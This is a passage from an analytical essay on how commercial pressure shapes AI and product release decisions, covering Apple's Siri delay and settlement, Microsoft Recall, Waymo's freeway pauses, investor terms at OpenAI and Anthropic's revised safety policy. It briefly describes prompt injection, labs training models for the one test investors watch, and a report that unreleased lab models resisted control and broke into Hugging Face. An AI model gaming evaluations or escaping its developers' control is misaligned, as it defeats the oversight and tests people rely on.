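- An operator needs the owner's approval to take over, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*.
- The software blurs people in the camera picture.
- Owners can mark "no-go" zones that the robot will not enter.

These measures should help, but they have gaps. Blurring people does not hide a letter on the table, a box of medicine or a bank statement on a screen. A guest or a cleaner may not know that someone is watching, and the owner cannot consent for them. An attacker who broke into the system might be able to see inside the house and move things in it. Customers have to rely on 1X to keep attackers out and to control what its own employees do.

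Operators are also expensive. If an operator costs $20 an hour (an invented figure), a subscriber who uses one for 25 hours a month uses up the whole $499 fee before 1X has paid for the robot. A buyer who pays $20,000 would use up that amount after 1,000 hours, or a little under three years at an hour a day. Until its AI improves, 1X must either pay these wages or limit how much help each customer gets.

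In the release model, the wages a company pays until its AI works are part of *c*. Using human operators therefore removes the pressure to release autonomous housework by a certain date, but replaces it with a monthly wage bill that grows with every robot sold. 1X might respond by improving NEO faster. It might also let the robot do a chore alone a little too early, or have each operator watch several robots at once, which would leave less attention for each home.

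1X could show which of these is happening by regularly publishing how many hours NEO works with and without an operator, and how many accidents happen in each case. If the operators' share of those hours fell while accidents stayed rare, 1X would be closer to delivering the robot it sold. But if operators' hours fell because of a limit on how much help customers could book, customers would be getting less from the product.

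## Sellers that postponed or withdrew the product instead

Apple and Microsoft each advertised an AI feature to sell new devices, then delayed the feature after customers had started ordering the devices. Twice in 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has stopped selling freeway rides throughout the United States. All three companies made these decisions despite having commercial reasons not to.

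### Apple's personalized Siri

On June 10, 2024, Apple announced a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, as part of a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. The new Siri would answer questions using the owner's messages, emails and calendar, and carry out tasks in apps. Apple said some features would arrive over the following year. In an advertisement for the iPhone 16, which went on sale that September, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of a man Ramsey had met at a café, and Siri gave it.

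On March 7, 2025, Apple said that these features were taking longer than it had thought and that it now expected to release them "in the coming year". Bloomberg reported that month that a senior Siri manager had told his staff the features worked properly only between two-thirds and 80 percent of the time. In June, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the company had a working first version but could not make it reliable enough, so it had moved to a new design.

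Federighi's reasons were about quality rather than safety, but the two overlap when an assistant can act for its owner. If Siri misunderstood one request in five, it might send a private message to the wrong person. The programmer Simon Willison guessed at the time that Apple was also worried about prompt injection, though Apple did not give this as a reason. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the AI follows them.

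If Federighi's account is right, Apple had something it could have released and chose not to. The delay would then be better evidence of a high standard than Tesla's missed dates for unsupervised driving, because outsiders can't tell whether Tesla had a usable product. But Federighi was defending his own department, and "not good enough to release" can describe anything from a slightly unreliable product to one that barely works.

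### The "Available Now" claim

The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body for US advertisers, reviewed how Apple had promoted the features. In April 2025 it recommended that Apple change or drop some of its claims, according to BBB National Programs (2025), which runs the NAD. Apple had put "Available Now" at the top of its Apple Intelligence web page, above descriptions of features that were not yet on customers' phones. Apple released several of these features in stages between October 2024 and March 2025, and the NAD found that the "Available Now" claim lacked support when Apple first made it (MacTech, 2025).

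Apple withdrew the video with Ramsey but disagreed with some of the findings, according to McKay's *Apple Pulls “Available Now” Claim from AI Ads After Watchdog Probe*. The NAD cannot fine companies and was concerned only with what Apple had told buyers. Apple could therefore satisfy it by changing the web page, without releasing anything sooner.

### The buyers' lawsuit

On March 19, 2025, less than two weeks after the postponement, Peter Landsheft sued Apple for false advertising. *Landsheft v. Apple* grew to include seven related cases, and in May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million. *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*, by the buyers' lawyers Clarkson, Danitz and King (2026), sets out the terms and the reasons for them.

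The settlement covers about 37 million iPhones bought in the US between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025. The lawyers' experts surveyed consumers and estimated that people would pay 5.5 percent more for a phone with the enhanced Siri. At an average price of about $1,110, that is $61 per phone, or roughly $2.26 billion in total. The settlement is about 11 percent of that total, which is the most the buyers could have won on this theory.

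Apple argued that it had delivered more than 20 other Apple Intelligence features and had said from the beginning that they would arrive over time. It also argued that buyers would have no damages left once it delivered the new Siri. Clarkson, Danitz and King took this argument seriously, because in a 2013 case against Hewlett-Packard a court had refused to let buyers sue as a group after a software update gave them what they had paid for. This defense gives a company a reason to deliver even after buyers have sued, but it would be much weaker if the product didn't work as advertised.

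A judge gave the deal preliminary approval on July 17, 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets a presumptive payment of $25 per phone, which could rise to $95 if few people file claims. It also rejects an objection by five of the plaintiffs, who thought some buyers had much stronger claims than others. Under the order, claims were due by the end of November. The final hearing is on September 29, 2027, and nobody will be paid before the court gives final approval.

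Buyers may get more than $25 per phone if few of them make claims. After the maximum legal fees and the other planned costs, about $174 million would be left, enough to pay $25 on nearly 7 million phones, or 19 percent of the phones covered. In three of the four earlier settlements the lawyers list for comparison, fewer than 4 percent of the people covered made a claim.

Apple had still not delivered the new Siri when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the settlement in May. In January, Apple had announced that it would base its next AI models on Google's Gemini. PhoneArena's *Certain iPhone owners are one step closer to receiving their share* says the feature, now called Siri AI, first reached iPhone owners in June 2026, in a test version of iOS 27. That was two years after Apple announced it, and only people who chose to install the test version could use it.

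### What waiting cost Apple

Customers paid about $41 billion for the phones covered by the settlement, so $250 million is 0.6 percent of the total. Apple took in $250 million from US sales of these phones in less than two days.

Only the part of the $250 million due to the delay belongs in *c*, the extra cost of waiting. Apple had been using the new Siri to sell iPhones since 2024, and buyers could have complained about the months before spring 2025 even if Apple had released the feature then. Waiting had other costs, including a separate class action over the delay in which investors, led by South Korea's National Pension Service, argue that they lost billions (Fortune (2026)).

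Releasing an unreliable Siri could easily have cost Apple more than the settlement. We assume here that Apple keeps 40 percent of a phone's price as profit. If a bad release led just 1.5 percent of these buyers to choose another brand next time, the lost profit would roughly equal the settlement. The delay therefore makes commercial sense even without any special concern for safety. A young company that sold only the assistant would have had nothing else to keep its customers happy while they waited.

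### Microsoft's Recall

On May 20, 2024, Microsoft introduced Copilot+ PCs, laptops with a chip designed to run AI on the device. Customers could order them immediately for delivery from June 18. One of the main attractions was Recall, which saved an image of the screen every few seconds and let the owner search everything they had seen. Microsoft said a laptop with 256 gigabytes of storage could keep about three months of these images.

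Security researchers soon found that Recall did little to protect the images it stored or the text it extracted from them. Kevin Beaumont, who had once worked at Microsoft, showed that the text was in an ordinary database that another program could copy. Alexander Hagenah published a tool that collected the data automatically, and James Forshaw of Google found that an attacker could read it without administrator rights. Malware that ran on someone's laptop for a few minutes could have stolen months of messages, bank details and medical records, including information about people who had never used Recall.

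On June 7 Microsoft announced that it would turn Recall off by default and add encryption. Six days later it removed Recall from the launch. The laptops still went on sale on June 18.

Microsoft sent Recall to members of its public testing program that November and released it more widely in April 2025. By then it had made several changes:

- Owners had to turn Recall on, and could remove it from Windows.
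- They had to confirm their identity with Windows Hello, which can use a face or fingerprint, to see the saved images.
- Recall encrypted the images and processed them in a protected part of the computer's memory.
- A filter tried to avoid saving passwords and card numbers.

*Tom's Hardware* found in December 2024 that the test version still saved some credit card numbers despite the filter. But the delay clearly made the product safer, though no one can yet show the same for Siri.

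Microsoft was not especially cautious with Recall. It had planned to give the product to buyers without first sending it through its public testing program, and outsiders found flaws that Microsoft's own checks should have caught. If Beaumont and the others had started a month later, customers would probably have received the insecure version. Although Microsoft changed its mind in time, the planned release is some evidence that a launch date makes a company more likely to skip a release gate.

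A US government review had blamed Microsoft in April for letting Chinese hackers into officials' email, and the company's president, Brad Smith, was answering questions about this in Congress on the day it withdrew Recall. This scrutiny also raised *L*, the loss Microsoft itself would bear from a serious failure. Microsoft had little to lose by waiting, because the laptops worked without Recall, which it did not charge for separately.

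### Waymo's freeway rides

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. In April 2026 several of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18 seven cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo also paused the rides nationwide.

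Waymo updated its software to recognize construction zones better and slow down in them. According to the report, Waymo began to resume freeway operations on June 25, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) dates the return to late July. The dates may differ because Waymo first drove without public riders.

The problem recurred on November 5, when three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says that its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt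 in the construction-zone incidents.

A ban forced Waymo to stop the rides in California, but it also stopped them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban did not apply. On November 20 it announced two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over traffic that police or workers direct by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

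Withdrawing a ride is easier than withdrawing a feature that a customer owns. Waymo owns every car, so it can change them all at once without asking anyone, and passengers pay only for trips they take. It also paused only its freeway rides, which were available in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and it still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

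Investors, however, have funded Waymo on the expectation that it will grow much larger. In February they put in $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October the company borrowed another $5 billion (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). It plans to use some of the loan to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The loan's reported interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above a benchmark (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). That margin alone comes to about $5 million a week, or $10 a ride at half a million rides a week, and Waymo owes it whether or not its cars can use the freeway.

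Waymo stopped freeway driving one day after the May incidents. In November it waited five days after the second incident, until California acted. It had taken out the loan between the May and November incidents, but the slower response is weak evidence that the lenders made it less cautious. Fewer cars entered the closure in November, and Waymo may have thought at first that it could fix the problem without another pause.

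The return to freeways is more worrying, because Waymo could withdraw the rides cheaply yet brought them back before it had solved the problem. It may have judged that the remaining risk was small. Waymo says its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers across 270 million driverless miles (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). If that also holds on freeways, a pause that sends passengers back to human drivers could cause more injuries than it prevents. But an average over all roads is weak evidence of the danger to a construction crew working behind cones.

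### How these cases differ from FSD

| | FSD | Siri | Recall | Waymo's freeway rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate price | Yes, up to $15,000 or a monthly fee | No, part of the phone's price | No, part of the laptop's price | A fare for each trip |
| Refundable | Hard to get back after an outright purchase; subscribers can cancel | Only by returning the phone soon after purchase | Only by returning the laptop soon after purchase | Little to refund, since riders pay trip by trip |
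| Promised date | None in the original written offer; many from Musk | Roughly within a year | June 18, 2024 | None |
| Visibility of failure | Low for rare but serious mistakes | High for wrong answers | Low for users, high for researchers | High when a car enters a closure |
| Who is hurt | People in the car and strangers | Mostly the owner | The owner and people on the owner's screen | Passengers, road workers and other drivers |

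FSD is unusual because it has a separate price. A Tesla owner can point to the $8,000 they paid for it, while iPhone buyers needed a survey to estimate Siri's value to them. If courts enforce the owners' claims, admitting that it cannot deliver should be more expensive for Tesla than for Apple, which delayed its feature for over a year and settled for an average of less than $7 per phone.

Refund rights probably had little effect on the decisions about Siri and Recall, because few people would return a good phone or laptop over one missing feature. The dates don't explain much either. Microsoft had the firmest date of the four and still withdrew Recall, perhaps because it could ship the laptops on time without it.

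How soon customers notice a failure seems to matter more. If Apple had released an unreliable Siri, millions of iPhone owners would have noticed within days. A driver can use FSD for a year without seeing it make a mistake that would kill a pedestrian, and will correct many smaller mistakes before they do damage. Tesla can therefore release supervised driving at a level of reliability that would be intolerable in a driverless car. Apple could also have relied on users to catch mistakes, by making Siri ask permission before every action, but Siri would not have been much use if it needed constant checking.

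The release formula predicts that a seller will accept more risk when strangers bear the harm, unless someone imposes a loss on the seller. California imposed one on Waymo by withdrawing its access to freeways. Tesla's supervised system leaves the driver legally responsible for much of what happens, which reduces Tesla's share of the loss.

These cases show that a company doesn't always release an ability after taking money for it. They don't show how often companies hold back, because they are well known for having done so. All three sellers also had a lot of money, either their own or a parent company's. Rabbit and Humane, which were much smaller, released products fairly close to their planned dates, though reviewers thought the products were unfinished. Perhaps only rich companies can afford to wait, whatever the terms of the sale.

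A better test would start from a list of all the AI features that companies announced in one year, including forgotten ones. Researchers could record whether each company had taken money, how much cash it had, and what its testers knew on the planned release date. They could find most of this for Recall but very little for Siri, because the public has seen few of the more than 14,000 documents that Apple gave the buyers' lawyers.

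## When investors have paid for a promised ability

Apple could postpone the new Siri because people kept buying iPhones without it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have no older business to rely on. Investors pay for much of their research, usually without a product contract. If a promised model is late, investors can refuse to fund the next one or demand a larger share of the company in exchange. They can also sue if the company misled them.

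### How investors' money creates an obligation

Investors often pay in stages. They might give a company $100 million now and promise $300 million more if it reaches a milestone, such as a sales figure or a working prototype. This resembles the deferred payments that Strausz proposed for crowdfunding. Paying in stages limits what investors lose if the project fails, but the company may reach the milestone without making the progress it is supposed to measure. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) models an entrepreneur who makes short-term results look better so that the investor will not shut the project down. An AI lab could do something similar by training a model for the one test its investors watch, or by skipping safety work that the test does not measure.

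A revenue forecast can create pressure even when no payment formally depends on it. Suppose a lab needs $10 billion, and investors value it at $100 billion including the new money. They get 10 percent of the company. If the lab postpones a model and they lower the valuation to $80 billion, they get 12.5 percent. If the lab later turns out to be worth $100 billion anyway, the delay has cost its earlier owners $2.5 billion. (These numbers are invented.)

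Computing contracts are a less obvious case. Labs reserve data centers years ahead and must pay for them whether or not an AI model is ready, so this bill does not add to *c*, the extra cost of waiting in the release model. It matters when the lab is short of cash and needs the revenue from a release to pay it. A lab with enough cash can use the reserved computers for research or more safety tests while it waits.

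### The conditions on OpenAI's largest investments

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI announced that Amazon would pay $15 billion first and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". Several news outlets reported that one condition was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If the reports were right, $35 billion depended on an ability that nobody had yet built.

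The public filings don't confirm that reaching AGI would require Amazon to pay OpenAI. GeekWire, a technology news site, found two events in them that could force Amazon to pay. One was a move by OpenAI to list its shares on a stock exchange. The other was a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon would have five business days to buy the remaining shares. Amazon redacted the definition of that event, so it might have been tied to a capability, a revenue figure or something else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not making new deals that would stop when it reached AGI, but that does not quite rule out a deal in which reaching AGI would trigger a payment.

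The commitment had limits too. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, the listing had to happen before 2029, and Amazon would owe nothing more if the two companies ended their cloud partnership.

Amazon paid the full $50 billion early, although the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had met neither condition. 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, citing Amazon's quarterly report, lists payments of $15 billion, $13.7 billion and $21.3 billion, the last made after the end of June. 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, relays the newspaper's explanation that Amazon agreed to pay in full after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. The old contract had given Microsoft almost exclusive control of OpenAI's cloud services. Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, sees the investment, which bought about 5 percent of OpenAI, partly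 as a way for Amazon to increase demand for its own computing services.

Two earlier deals also had conditions, and neither concerned what a model could do.

| Investor | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, 2025 | It could halve a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure by the end of the year | OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank paid in full |
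| Nvidia, 2025 | It would invest up to $100 billion in steps as OpenAI brought new data centers into use | The plan never became a binding contract, and Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in 2026 instead |
| Amazon, 2026 | $35 billion depended on a stock listing or a secret milestone | Amazon paid before either happened |

These investors seem to have cared about corporate control, computer chips and cloud contracts at least as much as about a particular model. No public document shows that any of them required OpenAI to release a model by a given date, or to meet a safety standard before releasing one.

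The secret milestone could still have affected release decisions while it was in force. If OpenAI could have reached it by releasing a model, waiting one more quarter for the $35 billion would have cost about $875 million, at a cost of capital of 10 percent a year. Waiting near the end of 2028 would have cost much more, because OpenAI could have lost the whole $35 billion.

### Musk's pay targets

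Executives can also have a personal stake in whether an ability arrives. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion. Tesla described it in its proxy statement, the document that a company sends to shareholders before a vote. The award has 12 parts, each worth roughly 1 percent of Tesla's shares. To earn one, Musk must raise Tesla's market value to a set level, from $2 trillion for the first part to $8.5 trillion for the last, and also meet an operating target. Eight of the operating targets are profit levels. The other four are:

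- 20 million vehicles delivered, including those Tesla sold before the award
- 10 million active FSD subscriptions
- 1 million robots delivered
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation

These products are defined fairly loosely. For the subscription target, FSD must offer "autonomous or similar functionality", so supervised driving appears to count. If Tesla's 1.74 million subscriptions keep growing by 67 percent a year, they will reach 10 million in about three and a half years, even if every subscriber still has to watch the road. A robot must use AI, but the definition does not seem to rule out a remote operator. The robotaxi target is stricter because it counts only cars with no human driver inside.

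None of the four targets includes a crash rate. Musk could therefore benefit from removing supervisors too early, or from making supervision less annoying so that more people subscribe. But he can't collect any of the shares for at least seven and a half years, and every part of the award also depends on Tesla's market value. A series of deaths in robotaxis during that time could cost him more than he would gain by reaching a target sooner. He owned more than a tenth of Tesla before the award, so he already had a strong interest in its share price.

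Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service months before the board proposed the award, so the award can't explain that decision. It might have encouraged Tesla to remove the safety monitors in 2026, but Musk had been promising driverless cars for almost ten years by then.

### Testing time at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team said the team had enough time to finish the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

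*The Wall Street Journal* added in September that safety staff had nine days for the work and sometimes worked 20 hours a day. Its sources said executives wanted to launch before Google's conference, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment from August rated the risk from persuasion as medium, which was low enough for release under its rules.

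In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, instead of the months they once had. Someone who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said testers had six months and found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, a newer model, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. METR, an independent testing group, also said it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

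A computer can now run in an afternoon some tests that took people weeks in 2023, so less testing time does not always mean weaker testing. But testers looking for dangers nobody has thought of need time to try things, and automation may help less with that. If the GPT-4 testers needed two months to find certain capabilities, a one-week test would probably have missed them.

Investors are hard to blame for either episode. In 2024 OpenAI already had a commitment of about $10 billion from Microsoft, and it did not complete its next large funding round until October, almost five months after it released GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced the $40 billion round less than two weeks before the 2025 report appeared. Google's conference explains the date of the GPT-4o launch better than any payment does. Still, investors may have looked more favorably on OpenAI in the autumn of 2024 because it had kept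 up with Google that spring.

### How investors and rivals push differently

Most writing about commercial pressure on AI labs treats investors and rivals as one force. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) partly separates them by distinguishing race dynamics, which push labs to deploy systems before adequate testing, from corporate indifference, which leads companies to accept known risks for profit. A cautious lab that owes its investors a return does not fit neatly into either category.

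Financial pressure can be distinguished from competitive pressure by what would relieve it. A lab with no rivals and three months of cash left could wait if someone gave it more money. If a rival was about to release a better model, even a lab with unlimited money would lose customers by waiting, but a rule that made both companies wait might solve that problem. In the release model, a payment lost by waiting is part of *c*, and customers lost to a competitor are part of *B*.

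The two forces can work against each other. By the summer of 2026, Amazon had also invested $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, according to 张. If OpenAI postpones a model and its customers move to Anthropic, Amazon loses less than an investor who owns only OpenAI shares. Amazon therefore has less reason to rush either company, as long as people keep renting its computers.

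A rival's release can lead shareholders to pressure a publicly traded AI company. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts may call Anthropic slow and too safe, even if Anthropic was right to wait. Shareholders who might otherwise have ignored the delay would then press Anthropic's managers about it.

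A competitor's model can also change how much harm a delay prevents. Suppose three more months of work on a model would cut the chance of a serious cyberattack by 2 percentage points if no similar model existed. If attackers could get the same help from a competitor's model three times out of four, the delay would cut the chance by only 0.5 points. The calculation is different when the danger is that the model itself will act against its developer's wishes, because a second model that might break out of its test environment adds to the danger from the first.

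### Safety rules that depend on other companies

Labs have written this reasoning into their safety policies. In April 2025, a few days after the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests and safeguards powerful models. Under the new version, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

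Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to the new version (2026), the company used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. The 2024 version did, however, make an exception if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it expects to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

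Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It admits that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy still contains commitments to delay, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
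| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | It will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could also afford | It will try hard to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The table contains no promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when the temptation to release would be strongest. In the policy, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations.

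Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, must both explicitly approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with other companies' models. For other reports, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The additional approval should make it harder to use competitors' models as a casual excuse.

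Anthropic's rewrite could also have pleased investors, because a promise to stop regardless of what others do threatens future revenue. But Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier that month and was not short of cash. The rival explanation seems more likely, though nobody outside the company knows what its investors said in private.

### What experts expect from a race

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

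One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of any risk. On average, they estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would lead to a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies continued as they were. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, their estimate fell to about 7 percent, one of the largest reductions in the study.

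A financial loss of more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, so these numbers are less alarming than they first appear. They are also the opinions of people who study AI risks, and according to the study, such experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. Each person rated only risks within their own expertise, and 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in this one. Nine worked at a leading AI company.

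Saeri and colleagues provide reasonable evidence that experts fear a race to deploy AI, but they did not ask about investors. Their definition covers the pursuit of "strategic or economic advantage", so one expert might have included worries about a lab running out of money, while another might have thought only of the United States and China. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the fear would remain if every lab had patient investors.

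### Bills and forecasts in 2026

OpenAI's plans require it to grow quickly. In November 2025 Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. The following February, CNBC reported that OpenAI was giving investors a lower figure of about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030, and forecasting more than $280 billion in revenue in 2030. *The Wall Street Journal* put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. To meet the forecast, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by more than half every year. A lab in this position probably has to keep releasing better models, or at least persuade investors that it will.

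Anthropic has also committed to spending heavily on computing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the document that Anthropic published in October before listing its shares, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. He also found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

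Anthropic has enough cash to postpone a model for a while. If it had to pay the $800 billion evenly over ten years (an assumption, since the real schedule may be faster), it would owe $20 billion a quarter. Its cash would cover more than six quarters of those bills even if it earned nothing. Customers would still pay for its existing models, so it could probably wait much longer.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that before a board approves a launch, the company's finance chief model a 90-day delay, including the continuing computing bills, the promises to customers and the effect on pay. If such a delay would cause a financial crisis, the company's power to pause a release may be of little use.

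### Who can insist on a delay

Anthropic's founders have given investors little direct control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The company must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

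Ordinary shareholders therefore can't vote out Anthropic's chief executive for postponing a model. They can still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive for the company and upset employees who own stock. But the same arrangement would also protect a reckless management from worried shareholders. Sharma points out that outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 percent of a certain class of votes for a year. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he doubts that the trustees are mainly an AI safety body.

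Anthropic told investors that it had postponed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also warned them that safety measures may slow it relative to competitors and affect revenue. The delay is evidence that a lab with large bills will sometimes wait. But it was a delay in training, and a company may find it easier to delay a model that no customer has seen than one that its sales staff have already promised.

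Warnings like these can also reduce pressure later. An investor who bought shares after reading that safety work might reduce revenue has less reason to feel cheated when it does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

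The insurance warning matters for *L*, the seller's own loss from a serious failure. A company can't lose more than it owns, and its shareholders usually can't lose more than they invested. If a model worth $500 billion to its owners could do $5 trillion of damage, the owners would bear at most a tenth of it, so they would have less reason to be careful even without a deadline or a rival.

### Models that employees think are too dangerous to release

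On November 24, 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release the strongest models safely. Some thought that researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

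Some of the employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety. They know much more about the models than outsiders do, but they were predicting a decision, and the companies had not released the models when the article appeared. So far, the delay is some evidence that both labs will hold back a model that could earn them a lot of money. But it may be brief, and the public does not know what tests the models would have to pass.

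An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither company gave a date or a level of risk at which it would definitely stop. Mowshowitz concludes from the stock-market filing that Anthropic does not intend to slow the development of frontier AI by itself, and wants the whole industry to do so together.

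Some people at the labs favor keeping the strongest models for internal use and selling products based on their work. A lab could then earn money from, say, a new drug or a mathematical proof without letting customers use the model that found it. This might satisfy investors, but as Anthropic's spokesperson put it, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A company that profits from using a dangerous model internally would still have a reason to accept too much risk, and outsiders would find it harder to examine the model.

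### Investors who agree to wait

Investors can also remove pressure by paying for a long period of research. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. The founders said the company would make one product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and that its business model would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion the following April, at a valuation of $32 billion, without a product. Daniel Gross, a co-founder, told Reuters that they wanted investors who would support a couple of years of research before the company brought anything to market.

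In the release model, both *B* and *c* should be low for such a company in its early years, because it has no customers who might leave and no quarterly sales target to miss. If it spends $500 million a year (an invented figure), $3 billion lasts six years. But its investors still expect a return, and after a few years the company may have to show them something. It will then face the same release decision as other labs, possibly with less money in the bank and no experience of releasing a model.

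Having patient investors does not free a company from competition either. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that avoiding the market kept his company out of the "rat race". He also said the company might change its plan, because the research could take a long time and people might benefit from seeing powerful AI at work. A company that waits for a single major release has to find its model's mistakes without learning from people who use earlier, weaker versions.

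Safe Superintelligence shows that some investors will pay billions of dollars without demanding an early product. Its example is weaker evidence that their patience makes AI safer, because the company had not yet faced a hard release decision when it made these claims. It would face a better test if its model worked well but failed a safety evaluation while its money was running low and a rival was about to release something similar.

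## Evidence from accidents and from other industries

No study has measured whether AI companies accept more risk after taking money in advance, and most of their records are secret. But after a fatal accident, investigators can obtain a company's emails and test results. In industries with many similar products or workplaces, researchers can compare those under pressure with those that are not.

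### Boeing's promise to Southwest

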